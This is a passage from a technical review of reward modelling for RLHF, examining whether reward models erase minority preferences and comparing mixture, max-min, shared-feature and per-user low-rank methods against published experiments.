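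In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on the principle that equally good responses should get equal average scores whichever group they serve. Their groups were researchers in eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the response was the real abstract. With 2,000 papers per field, each of the eight reward models tested gave significantly different average scores to the two fields in at least 23 of the 28 pairs.

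Differences in a reward model's average score between prompts have almost no bearing on minority preferences, because they don't affect how the model ranks responses to the same prompt. The benchmark cannot measure that ranking, because it has only one response per prompt and no choices by members of the groups.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or white, or female or male, and selected 1,737 pairs for which the right answer should be the same. A chatbot generated 16 responses to each prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored each response under both prompts. The researchers kept only responses that fit both prompts without rewording, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt.

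The reward model gave the same response a higher score under the white prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 74%. The size of the difference depended on which prompt had produced the response:

| Detail changed | Extra score under the white or male prompt, for responses generated from that prompt | Extra score under the white or male prompt, for responses generated from the Black or female prompt |
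|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Gender | 0.379 | 0.088 |

Demir and colleagues split these figures into two parts. The average of each row, about 0.24 for race and 0.23 for gender, is a constant bonus for white or male prompts. It doesn't affect the chatbot's training, which compares responses to the same prompt. Half the difference within each row, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, is a bonus that a response gets when it is scored with the prompt that produced it. This bonus affects training because it changes which response ranks higher.

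Suppose two responses, one generated from each prompt in a race pair, would score equally without this bonus. With it, each scores 0.09 higher than the other under its own prompt, which means the reward model predicts it would be preferred only 52% of the time. But if both responses start out equally likely, the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 turns that gap into odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring response. When the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter chatbot with this reward model, its responses to the paired prompts became less similar.

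This does not show whether anyone's preferences are harmed, because Black and female users did not choose between the responses. An AI model decided which pairs should get the same answer, following a policy the researchers developed with domain experts. If members of a group did want different answers to some of these questions, a reward model would need this sort of sensitivity to serve them. Demir and colleagues allow for such cases elsewhere in their dataset, which includes 379 pairs where the answer should depend on the demographic detail and 466 where either approach is acceptable.

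Reward models for image generators show larger effects of the same general type. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted generated images to raise their scores, using prompts that didn't mention race. After adjustment with two of the reward models, HPS and ImageReward, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as images of white people. This is a serious failure in who appears in the pictures, but the experiment didn't test minority preferences, which would require measuring which pictures Black users choose.

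### Why released models cannot isolate capacity

Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are also fairer, which might suggest that larger models treat groups more equally. By their main measure, the two fairest models were ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, and Nemotron-4, with 340 billion. These were also the top two on RewardBench. The table shows six of the eight models:

| Reward model | Parameters | Largest gap between fields, as a share of the mean score | F-statistic |
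|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 10% | 70 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | 12% | 428 |
| Eurus | 7 billion | 40% | 156 |
| GRM | 8 billion | 82% | 135 |
| FsfairX | 8 billion | 112% | 233 |
| Tulu 2.5 | 13 billion | 263% | 385 |

ArmoRM, GRM and FsfairX all use the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, but their gaps range from 10% to 112%, so size cannot explain the difference. Their developers used different comparisons and training methods, and either could affect how a model scores different fields. Nemotron-4's developers also changed much more than the number of parameters. Even if everything else were equal, comparing one model of 340 billion parameters with seven of 13 billion or fewer would give only weak evidence about the effect of size.

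The percentage is also unreliable. If two fields have average scores of 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9% without changing any rankings. The F-statistic, which compares the variation between fields with the variation within them, is unaffected by such a shift. By that measure ArmoRM is still the fairest, but Nemotron-4 is the second least fair of the eight.

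The other tests of released models have the same limitation. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Beaver has the lowest alignment on PRISM and the larger of two Pythia models has the highest, yet both have about 7 billion parameters. The smaller Pythia model, with 1.4 billion parameters, has an alignment of 0.833, compared with 0.930 for the larger one. This difference may not be due to size, because the two are different releases and their file names indicate 2.5 passes over the training data for the smaller model and one for the larger.

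The study also suggests that small reward models may be unable to recognize stereotypes. On a test comparing stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and absurd sentences, the smaller Pythia model showed no clear preference, but neither did Beaver, which is about five times as large.

Among the reward models Mire and colleagues tested were two InternLM2 models, with 1.8 and 20 billion parameters. Both were 4 percentage points less accurate on AAL text. The larger model still scored higher on that text, at 85% against 79%, because it was more accurate overall. If the developers trained both on the same comparisons, this would suggest that size improves accuracy for AAL writers without narrowing the gap between them and everyone else. But one pair of models can't establish a trend. Demir and colleagues measured prompt sensitivity in only one reward model, so their experiment provides no evidence about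 the effect of size.

### Experiments that vary the size

A better approach is to train reward models of different sizes on the same data, as Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) did in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used Pythia models of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. After removing the few examples about politics from four datasets of true and false statements, they trained each size of model on five random splits of each dataset. The reward models scored 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

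The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the difference usually grew with model size. The training data contained no votes on political questions, so the larger models were not learning a majority's politics from annotators. Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause. Stylistic quirks seemed a likely explanation for one dataset but not for the other three.

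This is good evidence that larger reward models are not automatically more even-handed, but weaker evidence about erasure. Conservative users would presumably choose the right-leaning statement more often, but the experiment did not measure their preferences. Accuracy also depends on how often the left-leaning statement scored higher than the right-leaning one in its pair, which average scores don't show.

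Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained seven reward models on votes from a legal-advice forum, then added different statements of identity to two copies of the same response. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose the copy beginning "I am a woman" over the one beginning "I am a man" about 90% of the time. Across all pairs of gender statements, including pairs where one copy had no statement, the favoured copy won an average of 94% of the time with this model and 87% with the 13-billion-parameter version. For race, the averages were 87% and 84%, respectively.

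These two models come from the same family and were trained on the same data, so this is close to a controlled comparison, but it covers only two sizes, and the improvement depends on the measure. When Kumar and colleagues put different gender statements on the better and worse responses, accuracy shifted by an average of 5.3 percentage points in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. There was no trend with size across model families either. The smallest of the seven models, with 350 million parameters, was least affected by race, but it was also the least accurate overall.

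In the largest of these experiments, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The answer with more net votes counted as preferred. The paper reports the models' Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets. Loss fell steadily with scale on tests that required a model to spot deliberate flaws. On tests with objectively correct answers, the larger models improved on more tests than the smaller ones did. Loss showed no clear trend on subjective tests, which used the preferences of people or AI judges.

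Averaging would produce this pattern, because people's disagreement keeps the loss well above zero at any model size, whereas a mathematics problem has one correct answer. Wang and colleagues instead propose that their models became less sensitive to style as they grew, while some of the subjective tests favour particular styles, such as longer responses. The results fit both explanations.

Accuracy for a small group can also change while the average stays the same. The labels are another problem, because net votes, like majority-vote labels, show only which item in each pair the crowd preferred overall.

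None of these three experiments reports accuracy on a group's own choices or varies rank or regularization while keeping the base model fixed. MaxMin-RLHF measured subgroup accuracy in its experiment with elementary-level and PhD-level answers, but with only one size of reward model. Experiments with per-user reward models vary the rank, but those models learn more than one reward function. How capacity affects subgroup accuracy in an ordinary reward model is therefore still an open question.

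### What a decisive experiment would need

A direct test would start with comparisons that record who made each choice. Several members of each group should judge some of the same pairs so researchers can identify real disagreement. Other comparisons should use prompts typical of one group, like the health questions in the earlier examples. PRISM could supply comparisons with known annotators, but researchers would have to collect the shared pairs separately.

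The researchers would then train reward models from one family at several sizes, using the same comparisons in the same order. They would need to tune the learning rate for each size, since a rate that suits a large model may leave a small one poorly trained. Larger base models have also learned more before preference training begins, so a second set of runs should keep the base model fixed and vary the LoRA rank. A third set should vary only the weight penalty or the stopping point. Repeating every run with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

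To interpret a group's accuracy, the researchers also need to know how high it could be. Let *q*ᵢ be the share of a group's members who choose the first response in pair *i*. A model that cannot tell the members apart does best by siding with most of them, so the ceiling on its accuracy is

$$C = \text{average of } \max(q_i,\, 1-q_i).$$

If the group splits 70 to 30 on every pair, a reward model can be at most 70% accurate, so one that reaches 68% has learned almost everything it can.

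With only two judgments per pair, researchers cannot calculate *C* directly, but they can estimate how often two members agree:

$$A = \text{average of } q_i^2 + (1-q_i)^2 .$$

This is lower than the ceiling unless every pair is unanimous or evenly split. In the 70/30 case it is 58%. To relate the two, let *d*ᵢ = |2*q*ᵢ − 1|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. Then *C* is half of 1 plus the average of *d*ᵢ, and *A* is half of 1 plus the average of *d*ᵢ². Since *d*ᵢ is between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of its square and at most the square root of that average. This gives

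$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

If two members of a group agree 65% of the time, the highest accuracy a reward model could reach for that group is between 65% and 77%. A model with 66% accuracy might therefore be close to the maximum or 11 points below it. Collecting more judgments per pair of responses would narrow the range.

Researchers should also report results separately for pairs on which the groups disagree, since a single ranking cannot match both groups' preferences at any model size. Otherwise, a large number of disputed pairs could hide a real effect of capacity on the remaining pairs.

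The test also needs plenty of data from the minority. With 500 independent held-out comparisons, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, so 500 comparisons from ten people would be less informative than 500 from a hundred people.

If limited capacity is erasing a recognizable preference, the model's accuracy for the minority should rise with size or rank on both training and held-out comparisons. If a penalty is responsible, accuracy should rise when the penalty is weakened and model size is held fixed. If the cause is averaging, accuracy on disputed pairs should stay below 50% in all of these runs and improve only when the training prompts include the annotator's group.

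## Mixture models that learn several reward functions

A developer can sometimes infer which group an annotator belongs to from that annotator's choices. A mixture model, or latent-class model, assumes that people belong to a few unobserved types and learns a separate reward function for each type. In the car example, one reward function would rank the direct response first and the other would favor the cautious one. A person's choices on similar questions would then indicate which function suits them.

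Suppose there are *K* types. Type *k* makes up a share α_k of the annotators and has the reward function *r*_k, and annotator *h* supplies the set of comparisons *D*_h. The likelihood, meaning the probability of all the recorded choices, is

$$\prod_{h}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\prod_{i\in D_h}\sigma\big(r_k(x_i,y_i^{+})-r_k(x_i,y_i^{-})\big).$$

The innermost product is the Bradley-Terry probability of all of annotator *h*'s choices, assuming *h* is of type *k*. The sum averages over the types because the annotator's type is unknown. Each annotator keeps the same type across all their comparisons, so the method requires a record of who made each choice, but no other information about them.

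### Sorting annotators into types

If the developer knew everyone's type, fitting the reward functions would be easy, and if the developer knew the reward functions, sorting the people would be easy. Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between the two:

1. Start with *K* reward models that differ from one another. If they were identical, every annotator would fit all of them equally well and they would never separate.
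2. For each annotator *h*, let *L*_hk be the probability of that person's choices under reward model *k* (the innermost product above). The probability that the person is of type *k* is then
$$\gamma_{hk}=\frac{\alpha_k L_{hk}}{\sum_j \alpha_j L_{hj}}.$$
3. Refit each reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, giving annotator *h*'s comparisons the weight γ_hk in model *k*. Set each share α_k to the average of γ_hk over all annotators.
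4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until little changes.

If step 3 finds the best fit each time, no round lowers the likelihood. But the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best, so the result can depend on the starting models.

Chakraborty and colleagues use a simpler version in MaxMin-RLHF, assigning each annotator entirely to the type with the largest *L*_hk and leaving out the shares α_k.

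For example, suppose one reward model predicts that people choose the direct response 80% of the time, and the other predicts that they choose the cautious response 80% of the time. An annotator chooses the cautious response twice and then the direct one. The first model gives these choices a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, and the second gives them 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, so the simpler version assigns this person to the cautious type. But if only 10% of annotators are the cautious type, standard EM multiplies the two probabilities by 0.9 and 0.1, respectively, and gives a 31% probability that the person is cautious.

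Chakraborty and colleagues tested their version on three pairs of groups with opposite preferences, including the groups that wanted elementary-level and PhD-level answers. Each test had 60 simulated users, 30 from each group. By the fourth round, the method had sorted every user correctly. This shows it works for simulated groups of equal size, but finding a small group is harder.

### How a minority can disappear from a mixture

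Suppose 900 annotators belong to the direct type and 100 to the cautious type, and the two reward models already have the right probabilities. The table shows how many annotators the next round would assign to the cautious type, depending on how many comparisons each made and whether the rule takes the shares into account.

| Comparisons per person | Shares included? | Cautious people assigned (of 100) | Direct people assigned (of 900) |
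|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 90 | 94 |
| 3 | Yes | 51 | 7 |
| 9 | No | 98 | 18 |
| 9 | Yes | 91 | 3 |

Neither rule works well with three comparisons per person. Under the rule that ignores the shares, more than half of the people placed in the minority's class belong to the majority. Under the rule that uses them, almost half of the minority is placed in the majority's class, where their choices have little influence. Nine comparisons per person largely solve both problems.

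A mixture model can also miss a minority's preferences because it has too few classes. Suppose, as with the programming, history and health prompts in the earlier example, that 45% of people strongly prefer the direct response, 45% mildly prefer it, and 10% usually choose the cautious one. With two reward functions, separating the 45% with strong preferences from everyone else again improves the fit more than separating the cautious 10%. The second reward function then has to fit the mild 45% and the cautious 10% together, and since 55% of their combined choices go to the direct response, it ranks that response first. Its accuracy for the minority is 20%, the same as with a single reward model.

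A third class would fix this. A developer who doesn't know how many types exist could add classes until the average loss on held-out comparisons stops improving, but a very small class barely changes that average. Each extra class also has less data to learn from.

### What the comparisons can reveal

Sometimes even unlimited data cannot determine the types. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of parameters could have produced the observed probabilities. In a mixture, sets that differ only in the order of the types count as the same, since swapping the types' labels doesn't change the probabilities.

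One anonymous choice per person is not enough to distinguish indifference from evenly divided preferences. A gets 50% of the choices if everyone picks between A and B at random, and also if half the people choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time.

Asking each person a second, similar question distinguishes the two populations. Indifferent people choose the same way twice 50% of the time, while people in the divided population do so 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). This assumes that both questions involve the same trade-off and that a person's two choices are independent once their type is known.

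Two choices from each person show how much people differ, but not necessarily how large each type is. If 40% of people chose A 99% of the time and 60% chose it 17% of the time, A would again get 50% of choices, and 82% of people would choose the same way twice. This population differs from the equally split one only when each person makes a third choice. With the equal split, 36.5% of people choose A all three times, compared with 39.1% with the 40/60 split. Reliably detecting a gap that small takes thousands of people.

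Even when each person makes only one choice, comparisons that cover several responses can be enough to identify a mixture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models over five or more items is generically identifiable from anonymous single comparisons. "Generically" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random would almost never be among them.

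Counting equations suggests why the theorem covers only five or more items. With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the observed share for each pair gives one equation. Each of the two types has *n* − 1 free scores, because only differences matter, and the size of the first type is also unknown, for a total of 2*n* − 1 unknowns. Four items give 6 equations for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 equations for 9. More equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so the proof uses algebraic geometry and a computer algebra system.

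The indifferent and evenly divided populations are among the exceptions. If two equally large types have exactly opposite scores, every pair splits 50/50 however strong the preferences are, because σ(*g*) + σ(−*g*) = 1. A population close to this exception may be identifiable in theory, but only from extremely precise estimates of the shares. The theorem assumes that the shares are known exactly and requires comparisons among at least five common items, whereas a preference dataset often has only two responses per prompt. A reward model would have to connect the types across prompts through shared features, which the theorem doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues also left open the case of three or more types.

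Rankings contain more information than single pairwise comparisons because one person makes several linked choices. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It picks the top item with probability proportional to e raised to its score, then repeats this with the remaining items. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proved that a mixture of *k* such models is not identifiable when there are 2*k* − 1 or fewer items. Mixtures of two types are always identifiable with four or more items. With six or more items, mixtures of up to ⌊(*m* − 2)/2⌋! types are generically identifiable, where *m* is the number of items. This allows 2 types with six items and 24 with ten.

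Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of an Irish election, which fitted four types to rankings of five candidates and interpreted the types as voting blocs. The negative result applies to four types whenever there are fewer than eight candidates, so quite different blocs might fit the same votes equally well. A developer who names the types in a reward model and makes policy for them runs the same risk.

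### Training one chatbot for the worst-off group

Learning several reward functions doesn't settle which one the chatbot should follow. If the chatbot knows a user's type, it can use that type's reward. Otherwise the developer has to combine them. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how well the worst-off group does:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

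In each round, the algorithm computes every group's average reward under the current chatbot, finds the group with the lowest, and updates the chatbot to raise that group's reward. Another group may then become the worst off, and the next round helps that one.

The table shows win rates against the starting model for max-min training and for training on a single reward model, again with GPT-4 as the judge. In the 10:1 columns, the second group is the minority.

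| Groups | First group: max-min | Single, 1:1 | Single, 10:1 | Second group: max-min | Single, 1:1 | Single, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary and PhD level | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Compared with single-reward training at 10:1, max-min training raised the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the first group's. But the max-min reward models were apparently trained on data from users split evenly between the groups, so single-reward training at 1:1 is the fairer comparison. Against that baseline, the second group gained 2 to 8 points and the first group gained 1 to 2. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so only the consistent direction of the gains counts for much.

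The max-min rule also needs the groups' scores to be on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't change its rankings, but it can change which group has the lowest average reward. A developer therefore has to choose a common zero point, for example by setting each group's average score for the starting model's responses to zero. The developer also has to decide how to handle the spread of the scores, since a group with strong, consistent choices will have larger gaps between them. Both decisions affect which group the chatbot is trained to help.

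### When the worst-off group is also small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that max-min training works poorly for small minorities, the groups that need it most. They repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes, and the minority's score fell as its share of the data shrank. The minority needed about 20% of the data to score nearly as well as the majority. The max-min rule gives a small group full influence over the chatbot, but only through a reward model trained on very few comparisons. In the usual theory, a reward model's error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a group with 1% of the comparisons has an error about ten times as large as it would with all of them.

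Their remedy is to let the groups share what they have in common. The reward for group *u* is

$$r_u(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^{\top}B\,w_u ,$$

where φ(*x*, *y*) is the language model's list of *d* features, *B* is a table of *d* × *K* numbers that all groups share, and *w*_u contains *K* weights for group *u* alone. (*K* here counts shared features, not types.) Everyone's comparisons help to learn *B*, and only the weights *w*_u depend on the group's own data. Like partial pooling, this is a compromise between one reward model for everybody and a separate one for each group. The developer must know who belongs to which group, or sort people with EM first.

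The experiments had two groups with partly overlapping preferences. On film reviews, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted mostly positive sentiment with some brevity. On mathematics problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed step-by-step ones. In the dialogue task, the majority cared about both helpfulness and harmlessness, while the minority cared only about helpfulness. The table shows how often each chatbot's response beat one from a chatbot trained on the groups' true rewards.

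| Task | Minority share | Minority: separate | Minority: shared | Majority: separate | Majority: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| Reviews | 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 34.3% | 15.4% |
| Reviews | 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 40.1% | 32.0% |
| Reviews | 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 16.5% | 26.0% |
| Mathematics | 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| Mathematics | 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% | 30.4% | 9.5% |
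| Mathematics | 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% | 4.7% | 8.2% |
| Mathematics | 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% | 10.4% | 7.9% |
| Mathematics | 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 3.2% | 8.2% |
| Dialogue | 1% | 33% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 10% | 30% | 32% | 46% | 44% |

Sharing features raised the minority's win rate in nine of the eleven settings, with the largest gains on mathematics when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. At 15% and 20%, the minority did better with separate reward models. This fits the idea that a group should rely on its own data once it has enough. But the separate models did worse at 5% than at 1%, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

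The majority's win rate fell in six settings, by as much as 21 points. But a lower win rate doesn't always mean worse responses on average. On film reviews, the majority's average score rose at all four group sizes.

One of the paper's lemmas can't be right. It states that the estimation error for every group shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, but if a group supplied no comparisons, nothing would determine its weights *w*_u, however much data the others supplied. Sharing features can reduce the amount of data a group has to supply. With 768 features and 5 shared ones, for instance, a new group's comparisons have to determine 5 weights instead of 768.

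Even this saving can't explain the experiments. With two groups, two shared features are enough to express any pair of reward functions, because each group can use one of them. Mukherjee and colleagues used 2 shared features for reviews and dialogue and 16 for mathematics. If the underlying language model is frozen, the best possible fit is therefore the same as with separate models. The gain probably arises because the majority's comparisons shape the shared layer early in training, and training ends before the minority's weights have fitted all the noise in their few comparisons. The benefit would then come from a form of regularization, not from a limit on capacity. The number of shared features limits capacity only when it is smaller than the number of groups, as in models that learn a low-rank reward for every user.

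### Starting from the majority's reward model

A reward model for a small group can also use everyone else's data if it is first trained on the whole population and then adapted to the group. The adapted model may forget what it learned earlier. *PAFO* measures this forgetting on two datasets with group sizes made artificially unequal. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences are least common. In DSP, three minority types make up 5% of users each, and two majority types make up 25% and 60%.

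The method first trains a reward model on data from all users. This model receives each user's identifier and examples of their past choices, so its scores can differ between users. The researchers then continue training copies of it on minority data to produce specialists. Finally, they train a single model to reproduce the difference between the scores that the matching specialist gives the two options in each training comparison, while still fitting the users' actual choices. For majority comparisons, they use the original model in place of a specialist. The final model needs no group labels when in use.

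| Reward model | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| With user information | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| Extra weight on minorities | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The standard reward model erases the DSP minorities' preferences, with an accuracy of 31.5%. Adding information about the user raises that figure by 38 points at almost no cost to the majority, which is what one would expect if averaging over hidden context was the main problem. (Two other methods that use information about the user stayed at 31% and 34%, so the information alone is not enough.)

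Specialization adds another 13 points to the minority's accuracy but reduces the majority's to 49.4%, so the specialist erases the majority's preferences instead. PAFO keeps only about a third of the specialist's gain for the minority on each dataset but avoids nearly all of the harm to the majority. Giving minority comparisons more weight brings the minority's accuracy within 2 points of PAFO's on both datasets, though on DSP it lowers the majority's accuracy by 2 points.

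Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, adapt an existing reward model to one country at a time. They used PRISM comparisons from seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Their method has two parts. Filtering keeps mainly the comparisons that the existing "global" model ranks wrongly, on the grounds that the others teach it nothing new about the country. Weighting then multiplies each remaining comparison's loss by

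$$W=\min\!\big(e^{(r_{\text{glo}}(y^{+})-r_{\text{glo}}(y^{-}))/\beta},\,1\big),$$

where *r*_glo is the global model's score and β sets how sharply the weight falls (it is not the KL penalty). With β = 1, if the global model scores the rejected response just 0.1 higher, the comparison keeps 90% of its weight. If it scores that response 1.39 higher, the comparison keeps 25%. The researchers reason that a strong contradiction of the global model is more likely to be an error or an extreme view.

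The table gives average accuracy over the seven countries for the smaller of their two reward models, from the OpenAssistant project. The last column covers only the comparisons that the global model gets wrong, so the global model's accuracy there is zero by definition.

| Training | All of the country's comparisons | Those the global model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% |
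| All the country's data | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |

Filtering alone makes the model much worse on comparisons that the global model ranked correctly, because every comparison it then trains on contradicts what it already learned. Judging by the two columns, it gets only about 36% of them right. Combining filtering with weighting raised overall accuracy by 0.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning, or by 1.3 points after the researchers tuned the settings. The largest gain for a single country was almost 7 points, in Mexico. With the larger, 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 reward model, no version gained more than 0.2 points on average over ordinary fine-tuning.

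Weighting works against the country's most distinctive preferences. Used alone, it lowered accuracy from 27.4% to 18.2% on the comparisons that the global model gets wrong. Oh and colleagues intend this because they want to avoid models that lean towards extreme opinions, and they caution that high accuracy on these comparisons is not necessarily good. But a minority's strongest disagreements may also be the ones it cares most about. Systematically discounting them is a risky way to prevent erasure unless repeated judgments show that they are errors. The approach also treats each country as a single group, so it can average away the preferences of minorities within the country.

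### Routing by content

A mixture-of-experts model also contains several reward functions, but it chooses between them in a different way. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, trained one on people's comparisons of robot trajectories, which are recordings of a robot's movements. For a trajectory *s*, the score is

$$r(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(s)\,r_k(s),$$

where *r*_k is the score from expert *k*, and the routing weights *g*_k(*s*) add up to 1. The weights depend on the trajectory and not on who is judging it.

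If a rarer preference applies to recognizable trajectories, a mixture of experts can dedicate an expert to them. But when two annotators disagree about the same pair, the model still gives that pair the same two scores for both annotators. It is a more flexible single reward function, so it addresses limited capacity but not hidden context.

Increasing the number of experts from one to four raised the trained robots' average benchmark score on six simulated walking and running tasks from 77.4 to 84.3. The four-expert model and the single model did about equally well with comparisons from 10 annotators, but the gap widened as the pool grew to 100. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of preferences in a larger pool. Model size may also explain some of the gain, since four experts have more parameters than one and the experiment included no single model of equal size.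 The researchers measured the robots' performance but not how accurately the reward model served different annotators, so it is unclear whether minorities benefited. Four experts also did worse than one at opening a door, with robots succeeding 74.7% of the time compared with 80.8%.

Without a corrective term in the loss, training soon relied on a single expert. The term prevents this by penalizing unequal average routing weights, but it also favours equal use of the experts, which doesn't suit a population in which one type is much rarer than the others. The penalty is small at the strength Yuan and colleagues used. With two experts, a 90/10 split in average routing weight would add only 0.0032 to the loss.

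### Should the worst-off group set the policy?

The max-min objective does not depend on how many people are in each group. Suppose 99% of people value response A at 1 and response B at 0.3, and the other 1% value A at 0 and B at 0.2. The worst-off group gets 0 if the chatbot always gives A and 0.2 if it always gives B. The max-min rule therefore selects B for everyone, which raises the value for the 1% by only 0.2 and lowers the average from 0.99 to about 0.30.

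A mixture model makes this objection more serious, because an algorithm creates the groups. Adding classes creates smaller groups, each with the same potential power over the chatbot. A class made up mostly of careless annotators, or of people who coordinate their answers, would have that power too. Since the rule acts on the lowest *estimated* reward, an error in a small group's reward model can direct all of policy training towards a preference that nobody holds.

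Defenders of max-min can reply that a group's size in the data is a poor measure of its moral claim. The shares α_k depend on whom the data vendor hired and may differ greatly from the shares among the chatbot's users. The small group also stops determining the chatbot's behavior once another group becomes worse off. In the earlier case where 80% of people value only A and 20% value only B, the max-min chatbot gives each response half the time. That lowers the average value to 0.5, compared with 0.8 for always giving A and 0.68 for matching the population's proportions, but each group gets half of what it wants.

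How much the majority loses from this depends on whether one response can satisfy both groups. The loss was negligible in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, where a film review could be both positive and short, but it is large in the 99-to-1 example. A developer could limit the loss by guaranteeing every group a minimum average reward and maximizing the overall average subject to that guarantee. In the example, guaranteeing the small group 0.02 would require giving B only a tenth of the time, and the average value would be about 0.92.

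## Whether per-user reward models recover real people's differences

A mixture model with too few classes makes people with different tastes share a reward function. Per-user reward models avoid fixed classes by learning a few shared reward functions and giving each person an individual blend of them. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write the reward for person *u* as

$$r_u(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^{\top}V w_u .$$

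Here φ(*x*, *y*) is a list of 4,096 features from a frozen reward model. Each of the *K* columns of *V* defines one shared reward function, and *w*ᵤ contains person *u*'s *K* weights. Mukherjee and colleagues used the same form for groups, and LoRe applies it to individuals.

A developer can raise or lower the model's capacity by changing its rank, *K*. Bose and colleagues trained on data from 643 people in the PRISM dataset. Separate reward functions for all of them would need about 2.6 million parameters, but with *K* = 5 the whole model needs about 24,000.

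### What a given rank can express

LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. With *K* = 1, the only possible weight is 1, so everyone gets the same reward function. If that function scores the direct response to the car question higher, the model can't represent someone who prefers the cautious one, because that would require a negative weight, such as −1.

A second column solves this problem. Let the two shared functions be *v* and −*v*, with weights *a* and 1 − *a*. The blend is

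$$a\,v-(1-a)\,v=(2a-1)\,v,$$

which runs from −*v* to *v* as *a* goes from 0 to 1. LoRe therefore needs two columns to express what one column could express with signed weights. The restriction matters at higher ranks too, because if all *K* shared functions score one response above another, so does every blend of them.

Signed weights remove that restriction, but a low-rank model can still leave out a small group. If a share *s* of people have rewards at a distance *D* from everyone else's, they add *s*(1 − *s*)*D*² to the variance between people. For a 5% group at a distance of 2, that is 0.19. If people also differ in how much they like long responses, with a standard deviation of 0.5, length adds 0.25. A model that can represent only one direction of difference, fit by minimizing squared error, would keep the direction with more variance. Here it would keep length and drop the group's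 preference. If the group made up 10% of people, it would add 0.36, and the model would keep its preference instead. The Bradley-Terry loss follows this rule only roughly, but it has a similar tradeoff.

### A formatting error in the published results

Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single reward function trained on the same features. Eldagla and colleagues later found a bug in the released code, which stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected one as a list. The rejected response reached the model inside brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone.

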